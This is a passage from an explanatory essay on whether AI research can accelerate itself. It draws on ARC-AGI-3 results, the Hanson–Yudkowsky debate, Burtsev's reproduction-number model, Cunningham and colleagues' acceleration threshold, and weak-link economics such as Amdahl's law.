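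Patel and Amodei also mean different things by learning. Amodei grants that models need trillions of words of training text, far more than any person sees, but says a trained model adapts very well to whatever is in its context, the text it can process at once. Patel wants continual learning, which would let a model keep what it learns from months of work. He agrees that it makes sense to teach common tools like browsers once, during training, but says most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company. He expected companies to release something they called continual learning in 2026, and thought reaching human level might take another five to ten years.

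### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning within a context, using turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This definition limits how much experience a system may use to acquire a skill.

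When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, according to results the foundation revised in April. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

It also scored 99.9% on the same games with a different harness, the program that connects a model to a game and carries information from one turn to the next. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the notes a model writes for itself. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense the history when it gets too long. Many reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this comparison, which TNW had also printed.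 The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a very large jump.

The gap between the two harnesses suggests that some models failed more because they lost track of what they had worked out about a game than because they could not work it out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported similar evidence in July. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Part of Astra's improvement on the standard harness may therefore come from taking better notes. ARC Prize found its notes unusually precise. For each game, Astra invented a shorthand to record where the objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next.

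Astra also needed little experience. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions taken by those who finished each level. With OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after AI began solving the games.

This is strong evidence of acquisition on a small scale. Astra learned the rules without being told them, from fewer moves than people needed and with no further training. If Patel's essay is read as claiming that language models can't learn something new after training, this result contradicts it.

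Patel's main complaint still holds, because what Astra learns lasts only as long as the game. It keeps its notes throughout one environment, but the test doesn't require that playing earlier games make it better at later ones. The score also doesn't show how Astra acquired its ability. Some of the games are public, so a developer could train a model on many similar ones. Such a model would already be familiar with the kind of game, though not with the rules of each test game.

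ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but adds that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the test, the foundation had said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The test's games are small and have fixed goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Research projects seldom have a clear signal of success, and their goals often change.

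### A loop that improves only research

AI could also become very good at AI research without becoming much better at other work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this by dividing AI's abilities into narrow and broad capabilities. Narrow capabilities help to find better algorithms, meaning ones that reach a given level of ability with less computing power. Broad capabilities matter for the rest of the economy. A better algorithm can raise both, but only the narrow capabilities feed back into the search for the next algorithm. In the model, whether that search keeps speeding up without more researchers or computing power therefore doesn't depend on broad capabilities.

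Whether broad capabilities keep pace with algorithmic efficiency depends on their elasticity, the percentage by which they rise when algorithms become 1% more efficient and nothing else changes. Suppose efficiency grows by 10% in the first year, 20% in the second and 40% in the third. If the elasticity stays at 1, broad capabilities grow just as fast. If it falls from 1 to 0.4 and then to 0.1, they grow by roughly 10%, 8% and 4%, so people outside the laboratory see progress slow down even though the research is accelerating.

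Cunningham and colleagues think the elasticity could fall because of a shortage of data. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so ordinary scaling might be enough to surpass people at improving algorithms, but practical work in other fields may need data that nobody has collected. Premise 3 would then be true, since gains in research would lead to further gains, but the result would not be general intelligence, even in the sense of breadth.

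They call the clean split "a strong simplification". A narrow acceleration would plausibly cover tasks whose results are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, and some of the progress could carry over to other work. The transfer experiments suggest that some carryover is likely but give little reason to expect it to reach all work.

AI research is not clearly narrow either. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with making models cheaper to run, where tests are quick, than with designing new architectures, where tests are expensive. If the loop of AI improving AI includes only the parts of research that are easy to check, it may not lead to much progress.

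Some people who expect rapid progress hope that companies will first build a superhuman AI researcher by training it on tasks, and that millions of copies will then discover how to make AI learn from experience. Patel finds this "super implausible", because the copies would have to solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century, while lacking a learning ability that children have. He may be asking for too much, since a program can find a good learning algorithm without learning as a child does. But it would need some way to tell whether a candidate algorithm learns better, and a full test might require watching the algorithm work for months.

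### Improvement without a reliable test

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, treat recursive improvement as one of four routes from human-level AI to systems more capable than large organisations. They think it could speed up progress enormously, but note that growth in finite systems usually slows as frictions build up, and that nobody knows when this would happen to automated AI research. One likely source of friction is the evaluator, because a process that keeps the changes that raise a score can improve only as far as the score tracks real improvement.

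Suppose an AI system proposes 100 changes to a training method, of which 10 are real improvements. An evaluator that judges each change correctly 95% of the time will accept nine or ten of the good changes and four or five of the bad ones. An evaluator that is right 70% of the time will accept 7 good changes and 27 bad ones. If a bad change does as much harm as a good one does good, a laboratory that relies on the second evaluator will make its method worse while recording every accepted change as an improvement.

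The problem grows as the easy improvements run out. When only one proposal in 100 is good, even the 95% evaluator accepts about five bad changes for every good one. If tests take little compute, such as those that check whether a piece of code runs faster, a laboratory can repeat them until most of the errors cancel out. This is harder when each test involves training a large model.

Repeating a test doesn't cancel out systematic errors. If an evaluator gives higher scores to long, confident research proposals, training on those scores will produce more of them, and the scores will rise whether or not the research improves.

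Amodei told Patel he was 90% confident of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His one basic uncertainty was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. Patel replied that stressing verification suggests a lack of faith in generalisation, since people get good at both verifiable and hard-to-verify tasks. Amodei answered that Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from verifiable tasks to others, but he gave no figures.

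*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports a controlled experiment on this question with small models. It separately varied the tasks the models practised on and what scored their answers. The scorer was either a verifier, which checks an answer against a known solution, or a reward model, a network trained to predict how good people would judge an answer to be. On mathematics and code, practising on ordinary chat requests with a reward model worked nearly as well as practising on mathematics with a verifier. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. On open-ended tasks, models trained with a verifier stopped improving early, whatever they practised on, and further gains required a reward model.

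Reinforcement learning can therefore improve work that has no answer key if developers have another way to evaluate it, and a learned reward model is good enough up to a point. But the reward model limits how far the work can improve, because it imitates judgements people have already made and is likely to be least reliable on work unlike anything they have judged. The experiment also had to use judges to score the open-ended answers, so nobody can check those scores against known solutions.

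Checking an answer is sometimes far easier than finding one, so people can build an evaluator for problems they cannot solve themselves. For example, a short program can confirm that a completed Sudoku grid obeys the rules, even if it could never fill in the grid. Zeng and colleagues use this asymmetry in several environments and suggest that it could one day help train models on problems too hard for people. They also tried having leading models of the time build the environments, but the results were not good enough without human help. The instructions were ambiguous, the checking programs could not handle the variety of answers a model might give, and the models often failed to find tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. The researchers ended up building all 400 environments by hand.

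## When do tools that improve tools produce lasting acceleration?

Better evaluators and faster training code both help later research, so premise 3, that gains feed into further gains, is true in many small cases. It is harder to determine how much each gain contributes to later ones. If these returns shrink from one round to the next, progress keeps its pace only while someone keeps adding researchers or computers. If they grow, AI progress could keep speeding up with no growth in either, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

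### A firm that improves only its own tools

In November 2008, the economist Robin Hanson described a hypothetical firm called UberTool on his blog, as part of a debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether an AI could improve itself very quickly (*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). UberTool has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. It plans to spend millions improving them over many rounds, and to keep the main results to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

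Hanson accepted that tools often help improve each other in cycles, as when A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. When the cycle is short and the help is large, the tools can improve especially fast. But these bursts usually end. He counted no more than three in human history that were large and lasting enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

The engineer Douglas Engelbart's 1962 programme was the nearest thing to a real UberTool. He proposed using computers to make people better at solving problems, including the problem of building better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. But Hanson recounts in *Friendly Teams* (2008) that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The team's tools had not made it radically productive,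 even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Engelbart never planned to take over anything. UberTool combines two separate ideas, a loop that speeds up and a single firm that gets far ahead of everyone else, and Premise 3 needs only the loop. People have kept using computers to design better computers and software since Engelbart's work, so his case is better evidence against a small team closing the loop by itself than against a loop that runs through a whole industry.

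Yudkowsky replied that a mouse contributes little to inventing better computers, because engineers still have to come up with the ideas and the mouse doesn't make them much better at it. He asked readers to imagine that each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point. AI would be more like that imagined mouse, because the thing being improved would also do the improving.

He admitted that a program could work on itself and still get nowhere. An optimising compiler rewrites other programs so that they run faster. If it makes itself 20% faster, it will usually just find the same optimisations sooner. Even if its extra speed somehow made it 20% better at optimising, the further gains would shrink:

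20% + 4% + 0.8% + … = 25%

Hanson found it hard to believe that modern computers gave people only a small advantage in building better ones. He also asked why only changes to a mind should count as recursive. Yudkowsky answered that what mattered was how much of an improvement people could reinvest in making further improvements. This is the more useful part of his reply because it applies to tools like the computer mouse as well as to minds. An AI that redesigned itself would have a more direct feedback loop than Engelbart did, but each improvement could still help too little with the next to keep the process going.

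According to a later summary of Yudkowsky's *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), he thought that a process good at developing other processes, once turned on itself, should either stall or improve explosively, and would almost never progress at a human pace. Today's AI research is a poor test of this prediction because people still do much of the work and so help set the pace.

### Faster chips and harder chips

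The chip maker Intel has run a loop of this kind for decades. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes a 2010 description of it by the software engineer Ramez Naam. Faster chips let Intel run more sophisticated simulations and automate more of its engineers' work, which helps them design even faster chips. Naam noted that Intel's growth nevertheless slowed as the company became larger, as Google's did, and he argued that negative feedback usually slows growth that positive feedback has started.

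The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that AI designing AI would be a less radical change than it sounds, because designing new machines already involves computer calculations that no person could do. He expects that if a million times as many agents suddenly started working on better software, hardware production and energy would soon limit their progress. He therefore thinks that whether intelligence can explode is basically a question of whether the economy can.

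A company's growth is a poor measure of its research, though. Intel's sales could level off while its chips improved faster than ever. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), readers discussed a more direct test, which was to estimate how much Intel's progress would slow if its engineers had to use computers from ten years earlier. Yudkowsky guessed not very much, which would make the loop too weak to be evidence about AI.

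A former Intel employee named Jed disagreed. He thought progress was probably close to proportional to computing power, and that engineers with computers from ten years in the future could finish a design cycle hundreds of times faster. He was less sure about manufacturing, which limits the number of transistors on a chip and requires many physical experiments that a faster computer would not speed up. He also said that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex.

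These are one man's rough estimates, but they suggest a better explanation of why Intel did not take off. Its loop may have been strong, with nearly all of the benefit used up in designing chips that were harder to design. Whether a loop speeds up depends on how much each improvement helps compared with how much difficulty it adds.

### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, turns this comparison into a single number. Epidemiologists use a reproduction number for the average number of people whom each infected person infects, and an outbreak grows only if it is above 1. Burtsev's equivalent for improvements in AI is:

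R = χ × a / σ

Here, a is how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of this benefit that remains after testing, approval and the building of the next model, and σ is the rate at which further progress becomes harder. The effects of an improvement grow over successive rounds of development if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

Suppose an improvement could make later research 3% more productive, but slow tests and a backlog of reviews waste half of that benefit. If the same improvement makes further progress 2% harder, then R = 0.5 × 3 / 2 = 0.75. Better tests might preserve 80% of the benefit, which would raise R to 1.2 without making the AI more capable. Burtsev concludes that self-amplification depends on the whole research process and need not begin at any particular level of intelligence.

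In his simplest model, doubling the researchers and computers makes progress faster without changing R. The speed of progress is therefore not evidence for or against self-amplification. Even when R is above 1, the amplification may take a long time to show. Its growth rate cannot exceed ln(R)/τ, where τ is the time an improvement takes to return as better research. If R is 1.1 and τ is half a year, the limit is about 19% a year, so the effect of a small improvement would take more than three and a half years to double. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's view that a loop either stalls or explodes, because one just above the threshold could look like ordinary progress for years.

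R can also fall. Burtsev considers an approach to AI that can take capability only up to a limit, and sets that limit at 1 for convenience. In his reference case the difficulty is:

σ = 2 / (1 − x)

where x is the capability reached so far. At the start σ is 2, halfway it is 4, and at 0.8 it is 10. If each improvement returned a constant gain of 5, R would fall from 2.5 at the start to 1.25 halfway and 0.5 at 0.8. The loop would stop amplifying when x reached 0.6. Capability would still rise after that, but each gain would help the next one too little to make up for the added difficulty. A new architecture could move the limit and start the process again.

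Burtsev presents such scenarios as demonstrations of how the loop could behave, not as forecasts. He notes that current tests measure parts of the loop, such as how well AI agents do research tasks, but not yet how getting better at those tasks affects the productivity of later AI development.

### Two tools that keep each other going

Burtsev extends the model to laboratories, companies and countries that learn from one another. Even if each has a reproduction number below 1 on its own, improvements that pass between them can keep the whole network improving.

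The same mathematics can illustrate two tools, although this adapts a model that Burtsev built for research organisations. Suppose one tool writes training code and the other tests it. After allowing for the added difficulty, each tool returns 0.3 of any gain to itself and 0.8 to the other. A gain of 1 in the code writer then spreads like this:

| Round | Gain in the code writer | Gain in the tester | Total |
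|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.33 |

In round 2, for example, the code writer gains 0.3 × 0.30 from itself and 0.8 × 0.80 from the tester, for a total of 0.73. The two tools' combined gain grows by 10% every round. With either tool alone, a gain of 1 would shrink to 0.3 and then 0.09.

If each tool returns 0.6 to the other instead of 0.8, the total gain falls from 1 to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.73, and eventually disappears. Such a loop can still be very valuable, because one outside gain of 1 adds up to 10 over all the rounds, but people have to keep supplying new gains to sustain it.

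The help also has to run both ways. If a better code writer gives the tester 0.8 but a better tester gives back only 0.2, the total settles into shrinking by 30% a round:

0.3 + √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.7

A long list of tasks that AI has improved is therefore weak evidence of acceleration unless the improvements help each other in a cycle, as Hanson's tools did.

UberTool's plan also has a weakness, because a firm that keeps its improvements to itself misses what others in the network would have built with them and shared back, including the thousands of small insights that Hanson thought Engelbart's team lacked. Because of the network, a study of one laboratory could also find no self-amplification even if AI research as a whole had begun to amplify itself.

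### What AI research would have to achieve

Cunningham and colleagues use the economics of research to derive a similar threshold. Their analysis centers on algorithmic efficiency. If it doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability.

Suppose efficiency is 100 and researchers add 10 in a year, for 10% growth. Once efficiency reaches 200, they must add more than 20 a year for growth to exceed 10%. If they add only 15, growth slows to 7.5%, even though the yearly improvement is larger than before. Growth therefore speeds up only if each 1% rise in efficiency raises the yearly improvement by more than 1%.

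Higher efficiency affects the yearly improvement in two ways. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and it makes AI more capable, which adds to the effort going into research. Four elasticities describe these effects:

- s is the percentage change in the yearly improvement when efficiency rises by 1% and research effort stays the same.
- c is the percentage rise in AI capability when efficiency rises by 1%.
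- u is the percentage rise in research effort when capability rises by 1%.
- p is the percentage rise in the yearly improvement when research effort rises by 1%.

The effect through AI passes through three links, so their elasticities multiply. Adding the direct effect gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

s + (c × u × p) > 1

Subtracting s from both sides and dividing by 1 − s, which works as long as s is below 1, gives a form that is easier to measure:

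p / (1 − s) × u × c > 1

Cunningham and colleagues call p / (1 − s) the return to research. They can estimate it from past growth without knowing p or s separately. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the yearly improvement must grow at that rate as well. If g is the growth rate of efficiency and h that of research effort, then:

g = (s × g) + (p × h), and so p / (1 − s) = g / h

A 2024 estimate is that efficiency triples every year. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort also tripled each year, because staff and chip numbers both grew at about that rate. Together, these rates imply a return to research of 1.

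Capability here is measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which the research organisation Epoch AI scores models by their results on many benchmarks. A 1% rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. With a return to research of 1, progress speeds up only if that gain raises research effort by more than 1%. A full point must therefore raise it by more than 1 / 0.065, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching models made its research more than about 15% more productive.

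For the actual figure, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points less. Early in that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, this is about 9% a point:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

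By this calculation, the loop is a little over half as strong as it would need to be. Reaching 15% per point would have taken roughly a tenfold increase in productivity over the same period.

### How far to trust the 9% and the 15%

The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and if the true uplift was twofold, the rise per point was about 4%. The fourfold figure also measures how productive people felt, while the condition concerns the whole research effort, including experiments that faster coding doesn't shorten. It comes from a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points run up to a different model, Opus 4.8.

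The 15% is just as uncertain. Published estimates of how fast efficiency grows differ widely, partly because some cover only the first round of training and others the whole of development. Changing that input alone moves the threshold a long way:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Rise in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (first round of training, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
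| 2.5 times (first round of training, leading models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (the value in the calibration) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all of development) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times (all of development) | 2.10 | 7% |

With the last of these estimates, 9% a point would be enough. That does not mean self-sustaining acceleration has begun, since an estimate that covers more kinds of progress should arguably also count more kinds of research effort. Laboratories do not publish how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents, so the growth of research effort is a guess. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If spending on agents has become large, research effort is growing faster than the calibration assumes, and the threshold is higher than 15%.

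The calculation also averages over more than a year, and the return probably rose during that time. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that self-sustaining acceleration is probably not happening yet, but their model allows for it in the near future. Given the inputs, the method is more useful than the result, because it shows which figures laboratories would have to publish for anyone to settle the question.

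### Do improvements get harder to find?

In older industries, steady growth has required ever more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Nicholas Bloom and others (2020), in which s was well below 1 in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. This fits Jed's account of Intel. Studies of software and AI algorithms, including one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), also suggest that progress would not speed up without some further feedback loop, because past improvements do not make new ones easy enough to find.

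The AI researcher François Chollet based a general objection on this pattern in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that science already produces the instruments and methods for doing more science, but its progress has been roughly steady while the resources devoted to it have grown enormously.

The pattern is real, but it comes from fields where people had to recruit and pay for every additional researcher. Better AI models can do AI research work themselves, which creates a feedback loop that was mostly missing from historical cases such as plant breeding. Those cases still matter because they show how strong the loop would have to be to produce lasting acceleration.

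Suppose AI did all of the research, and each 1% gain in efficiency gave a laboratory 1% more research effort, for instance by letting it run more AI researchers on the same computers. Then u × c = 1, and the outcome depends only on whether the return to research is above 1. The 2024 estimate is almost exactly 1. Progress would keep speeding up if the return were 1.2, but would slow down at 0.8 even with no people involved. Good took a return above 1 for granted when he argued for an intelligence explosion.

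AI agents also appear to stop finding improvements sooner than people do. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared how well agents and people sped up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Its researchers estimated from interviews with human contributors that each 1% of extra speed cost about $2,500 in labour. The agents' first improvements were cheap, but their progress almost stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly take the fruit within reach and then find little more.

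That result comes from a single run on one task, and a more capable model might discover harder-to-find improvements. It is evidence that running the same model for longer is a poor substitute for having a better one, so that part of the loop looks weak. The part that runs through more capable models could still be strong.

Whether acceleration lasts also depends on where algorithmic progress comes from. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most of it is really progress in data. Developers seem able to gain only once from filtering out bad training text, but they may be able to keep building new environments for reinforcement learning, and AI could increasingly help.

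### Can better research replace more computing power?

Ideas for improvements have to be tested, which takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10% to the final training of released models. If AI supplied a hundred times as much research labour but computing power stayed the same, most of the new ideas might have to wait to be tested.

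How much this matters depends on how well labour can substitute for experiments. Better researchers can choose more promising experiments, learn more from small ones and work out some answers on paper. Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, which is high when more of one input can easily make up for less of another. Suppose labour and computing power start out equally important, and labour then rises 100-fold while computing power stays fixed. A standard economic formula gives these results for three illustrative values:

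| Elasticity of substitution | How much total research effort rises |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (labour is a poor substitute) | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2 (labour is a good substitute) | 30 times |

In the first case, even unlimited labour could at most double research effort, so the strength of the loop would fall towards zero as the number of AI researchers grew.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure the real value from how laboratories' use of labour and computing power changed with their relative prices, but their findings were inconclusive. The data were poor, and nobody knows whether experiments have to grow with the leading models. If small experiments are a good guide to large models, AI researchers can do a great deal with the computers they have; otherwise, extra researchers will help much less. Cunningham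 and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, which would be expensive, or asking research managers how much more they could achieve with twice the staff, twice the computers, or both.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues raise a different problem in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They found that algorithms had improved much more for large training runs than for small ones. Some of the progress that people credit to better ideas may therefore depend on growing computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which A is the quality of the algorithms, T the computing power used for training, and C the resulting capability:

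C = min(A, T) × T

With T at 10, improving A from 5 to 10 raises capability from 50 to 100. Improving A further does nothing, because the computers are too small to use the better algorithms. If T rises to 20, an A of 20 gives a capability of 400. Under these conditions, an automated laboratory could discover excellent algorithms and gain almost nothing from them until someone built more computers.

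However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they had large computers. Those who expected computing power to keep growing had little reason to look for methods that worked best without that growth. Cunningham and colleagues think that an AI with a fixed supply of computing power might look for different methods and learn to make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Past data cannot settle this, because nobody has yet put that much effort into improving AI with fixed computing power.

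Computing power can also grow. AI companies spend revenue from better models on more chips, and investors pay for many more. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop adds to the one that runs through algorithms, and could in principle cause acceleration without better algorithms if more capable AI raised output enough to pay for ever more computers. They expect the economic loop to work more slowly, and local opposition can also hold it back. In the first three months of 2026, such opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States. Vinding is right that the limit on this loop is how fast the economy can grow, but his argument has less force where an AI can find a better way to use the computers a laboratory already owns.

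## What happens while some research tasks still need people?

People's time, like computing power, can limit the pace of AI research. As AI takes over more of a project, the work that still needs people takes up a growing share of the project's time. People can therefore have more effect on the pace of research even as they do less of it, until AI takes over their part too.

### A project of 100 hours

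Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, with one task following another. People are needed for 10 of those hours, to choose the question, look into an odd result halfway through and decide what the findings mean. AI can do the other 90 hours of work, at first no faster than people did.

| Stage | AI's hours | People's hours | Total | Speed-up | People's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
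| AI works at human speed | 90 | 10 | 100 | 1 | 10% |
| AI works 10 times faster | 9 | 10 | 19 | 5.3 | 53% |
| AI works 100 times faster | 0.9 | 10 | 10.9 | 9.2 | 92% |
| AI does everything 100 times faster | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 0% |

Going from 10 to 100 times faster is a huge improvement in AI, but it doesn't even double the speed of the project. No further improvement in the same tasks could bring the total below 10 hours. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law:

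speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / k)

Here h is the share of the original time that needs people, and k is how many times faster AI does the rest. If h is 0.1, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 10 times, however large k becomes.

At the start, a researcher who worked twice as fast would cut the project from 100 hours to 95. Once AI does its part 100 times faster, the same researcher would cut it from 10.9 hours to 5.9. Her speed is then far more valuable to the laboratory, although she does the same amount of work. Her speed stops mattering when AI takes over her 10 hours of work.

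Steady automation can therefore end in a jump. Suppose AI takes over one more hour of the original project every month, and does each hour's work 100 times faster than a person. The project runs about twice as fast as at the start after 50 months, 9.2 times as fast after 90, about 50 times as fast after 99, and 100 times as fast after 100. Automating the last hour doubles the speed of research, as automating the first 50 hours did. Every month saves the same 0.99 hours, but that saving is a much larger part of a 2-hour project than of a 100-hour one.

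The jump would probably be more gradual than the monthly schedule makes it look. The last hours of work to be automated are likely to involve research judgement, where AI has done worst. If they take years to automate, the final gains will be spread over years too. If the last hour is never automated, the speed-up will stop at about 50-fold.

The example also assumes that the laboratory doesn't reorder tasks, move people or money to the slow part, or redesign the work. Real laboratories can do all three. A researcher who starts a second project while AI works on the first spends only 10 hours of her own time on each, so she can finish ten times as many projects as before. She reaches that limit once AI works 10 times faster, even though each project still takes 19 hours, and further speedups don't let her finish more.

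The laboratory could also put more people on the slow part. Ten people can divide up 50 separate code changes to check, but they can't interpret a single surprising result ten times as fast as one person could.

### Weak links

Economists call tasks complements when doing more of one can't fully make up for doing too little of another. The scarce tasks are the weak links. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a model of AI and economic growth on this idea in 2017. Cunningham and colleagues treat the model as the foundation of the economics of recursive improvement, because the three economists used it to derive the conditions under which automation could make growth accelerate or even explode.

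Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the idea to research itself:

rate of progress = ζ × Z^φ × [∫ r(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ)

Z is whatever the research is trying to improve, such as the efficiency of an algorithm, and ζ is a constant that sets the scale. Past progress makes further progress easier if φ is positive and harder if φ is negative. The letter j labels the research tasks, which the model spreads evenly between 0 and 1, and r(j) is the amount of task j that gets done. The integral adds up all the tasks.

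The key parameter, θ, is negative and measures how badly a shortage in one task holds up the whole. When θ is −1, the bracket is a harmonic mean, the type of average used in Amdahl's law. That value of θ corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, at which unlimited labour could at most double research effort.

Unlike the 100-hour example, this model lets a laboratory move its budget to where it helps most. Suppose AI and other machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do. With θ at −1, the largest possible speed-up would be:

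1 / (people's share of research spending)²

If people accounted for 10% of spending, the ceiling would be 100 rather than 10. One factor of 10 comes from the time saved, as before, and the other comes from spending the money saved on ten times as much human work. A laboratory can get the second factor only if more people can finish the human part sooner, so the ceiling is too high for tasks that can't be divided among more people.

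Across research in general, labour accounts for about two thirds of spending in the United States and other rich countries. Starting from that share, the model gives the following ceilings for infinitely productive machines:

| Share of people's current research tasks that AI takes over | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

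As in the 100-hour example, the gains in the table are modest for a long time and enormous near the end. Even the 2.25 in the top row is a high estimate, since much research equipment is things like microscopes and particle accelerators. If AI did only half of the machines' work, infinitely productive AI would raise the rate of progress by 44%.

Benjamin Jones calculates that AI would have to take over at least about half of people's tasks to speed up research tenfold, however good it was at them. If it took over 60%, machines would need to become about 100 times as productive as they are now. At 80%, they would need to become about 10 times as productive. Taking over more tasks therefore helps more than getting better at the old ones, but it isn't enough alone. If machines already did half of the tasks and AI took over the rest with no gain in productivity, research would go only 2.25 times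 as fast.

All these figures depend on θ. The value of −1 comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, who estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found a negative value in every field, with a median of about −1. But they measured the effect of changing the people on a team, which is indirect evidence about the effect of improving machines.

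The history of computing supports the idea more directly. Benjamin Jones notes that his computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix for a statistical analysis, a task that would take him a lifetime by hand. Economics hasn't advanced nearly as much, because choosing what to analyse and making sense of the answer still take time. The comparison is good evidence that speeding up one task does little for a whole field, but it is weaker evidence about AI, which can also take over new tasks.

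He expects the effect to vary by field. In pure mathematics or software design, which consist almost entirely of thinking, a very capable AI could greatly speed up progress. In drug development and particle physics, the need for experiments would limit the speedup. AI research falls in between, since much of it is thinking and programming but its experiments take time and computing power.

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes the same argument about the whole economy. Computers invert matrices very quickly, he writes, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He argues that growth will accelerate only once AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) takes his argument as a strong reason to expect modest growth effects for at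 least a decade or two, even if AI keeps improving very quickly.

People who accept this arithmetic can still make very different forecasts. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, found that machines' productivity at individual tasks had grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites that paper's predictions that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

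The paper's fastest scenario has the economy growing 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30%, largely because its author expects automation sooner than Jones and Tonetti do. Both figures are for the whole economy, including work such as building houses and caring for the sick. AI research has fewer physical tasks, so its weak links could disappear much earlier.

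Some people who expect the most from AI also agree that the last tasks matter. Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century full automation* accepts the objection that automating "almost everything" could be very different from automating everything. It says that the changes it describes would need extreme levels of automation, with at most a few small tasks left to people.

### Growth spurts

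Weak links can also exist among the tasks that AI does itself. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, and show how this could produce a growth spurt, an acceleration that feeds on itself for a while and then stops. Suppose that training a model requires two processes whose costs add:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

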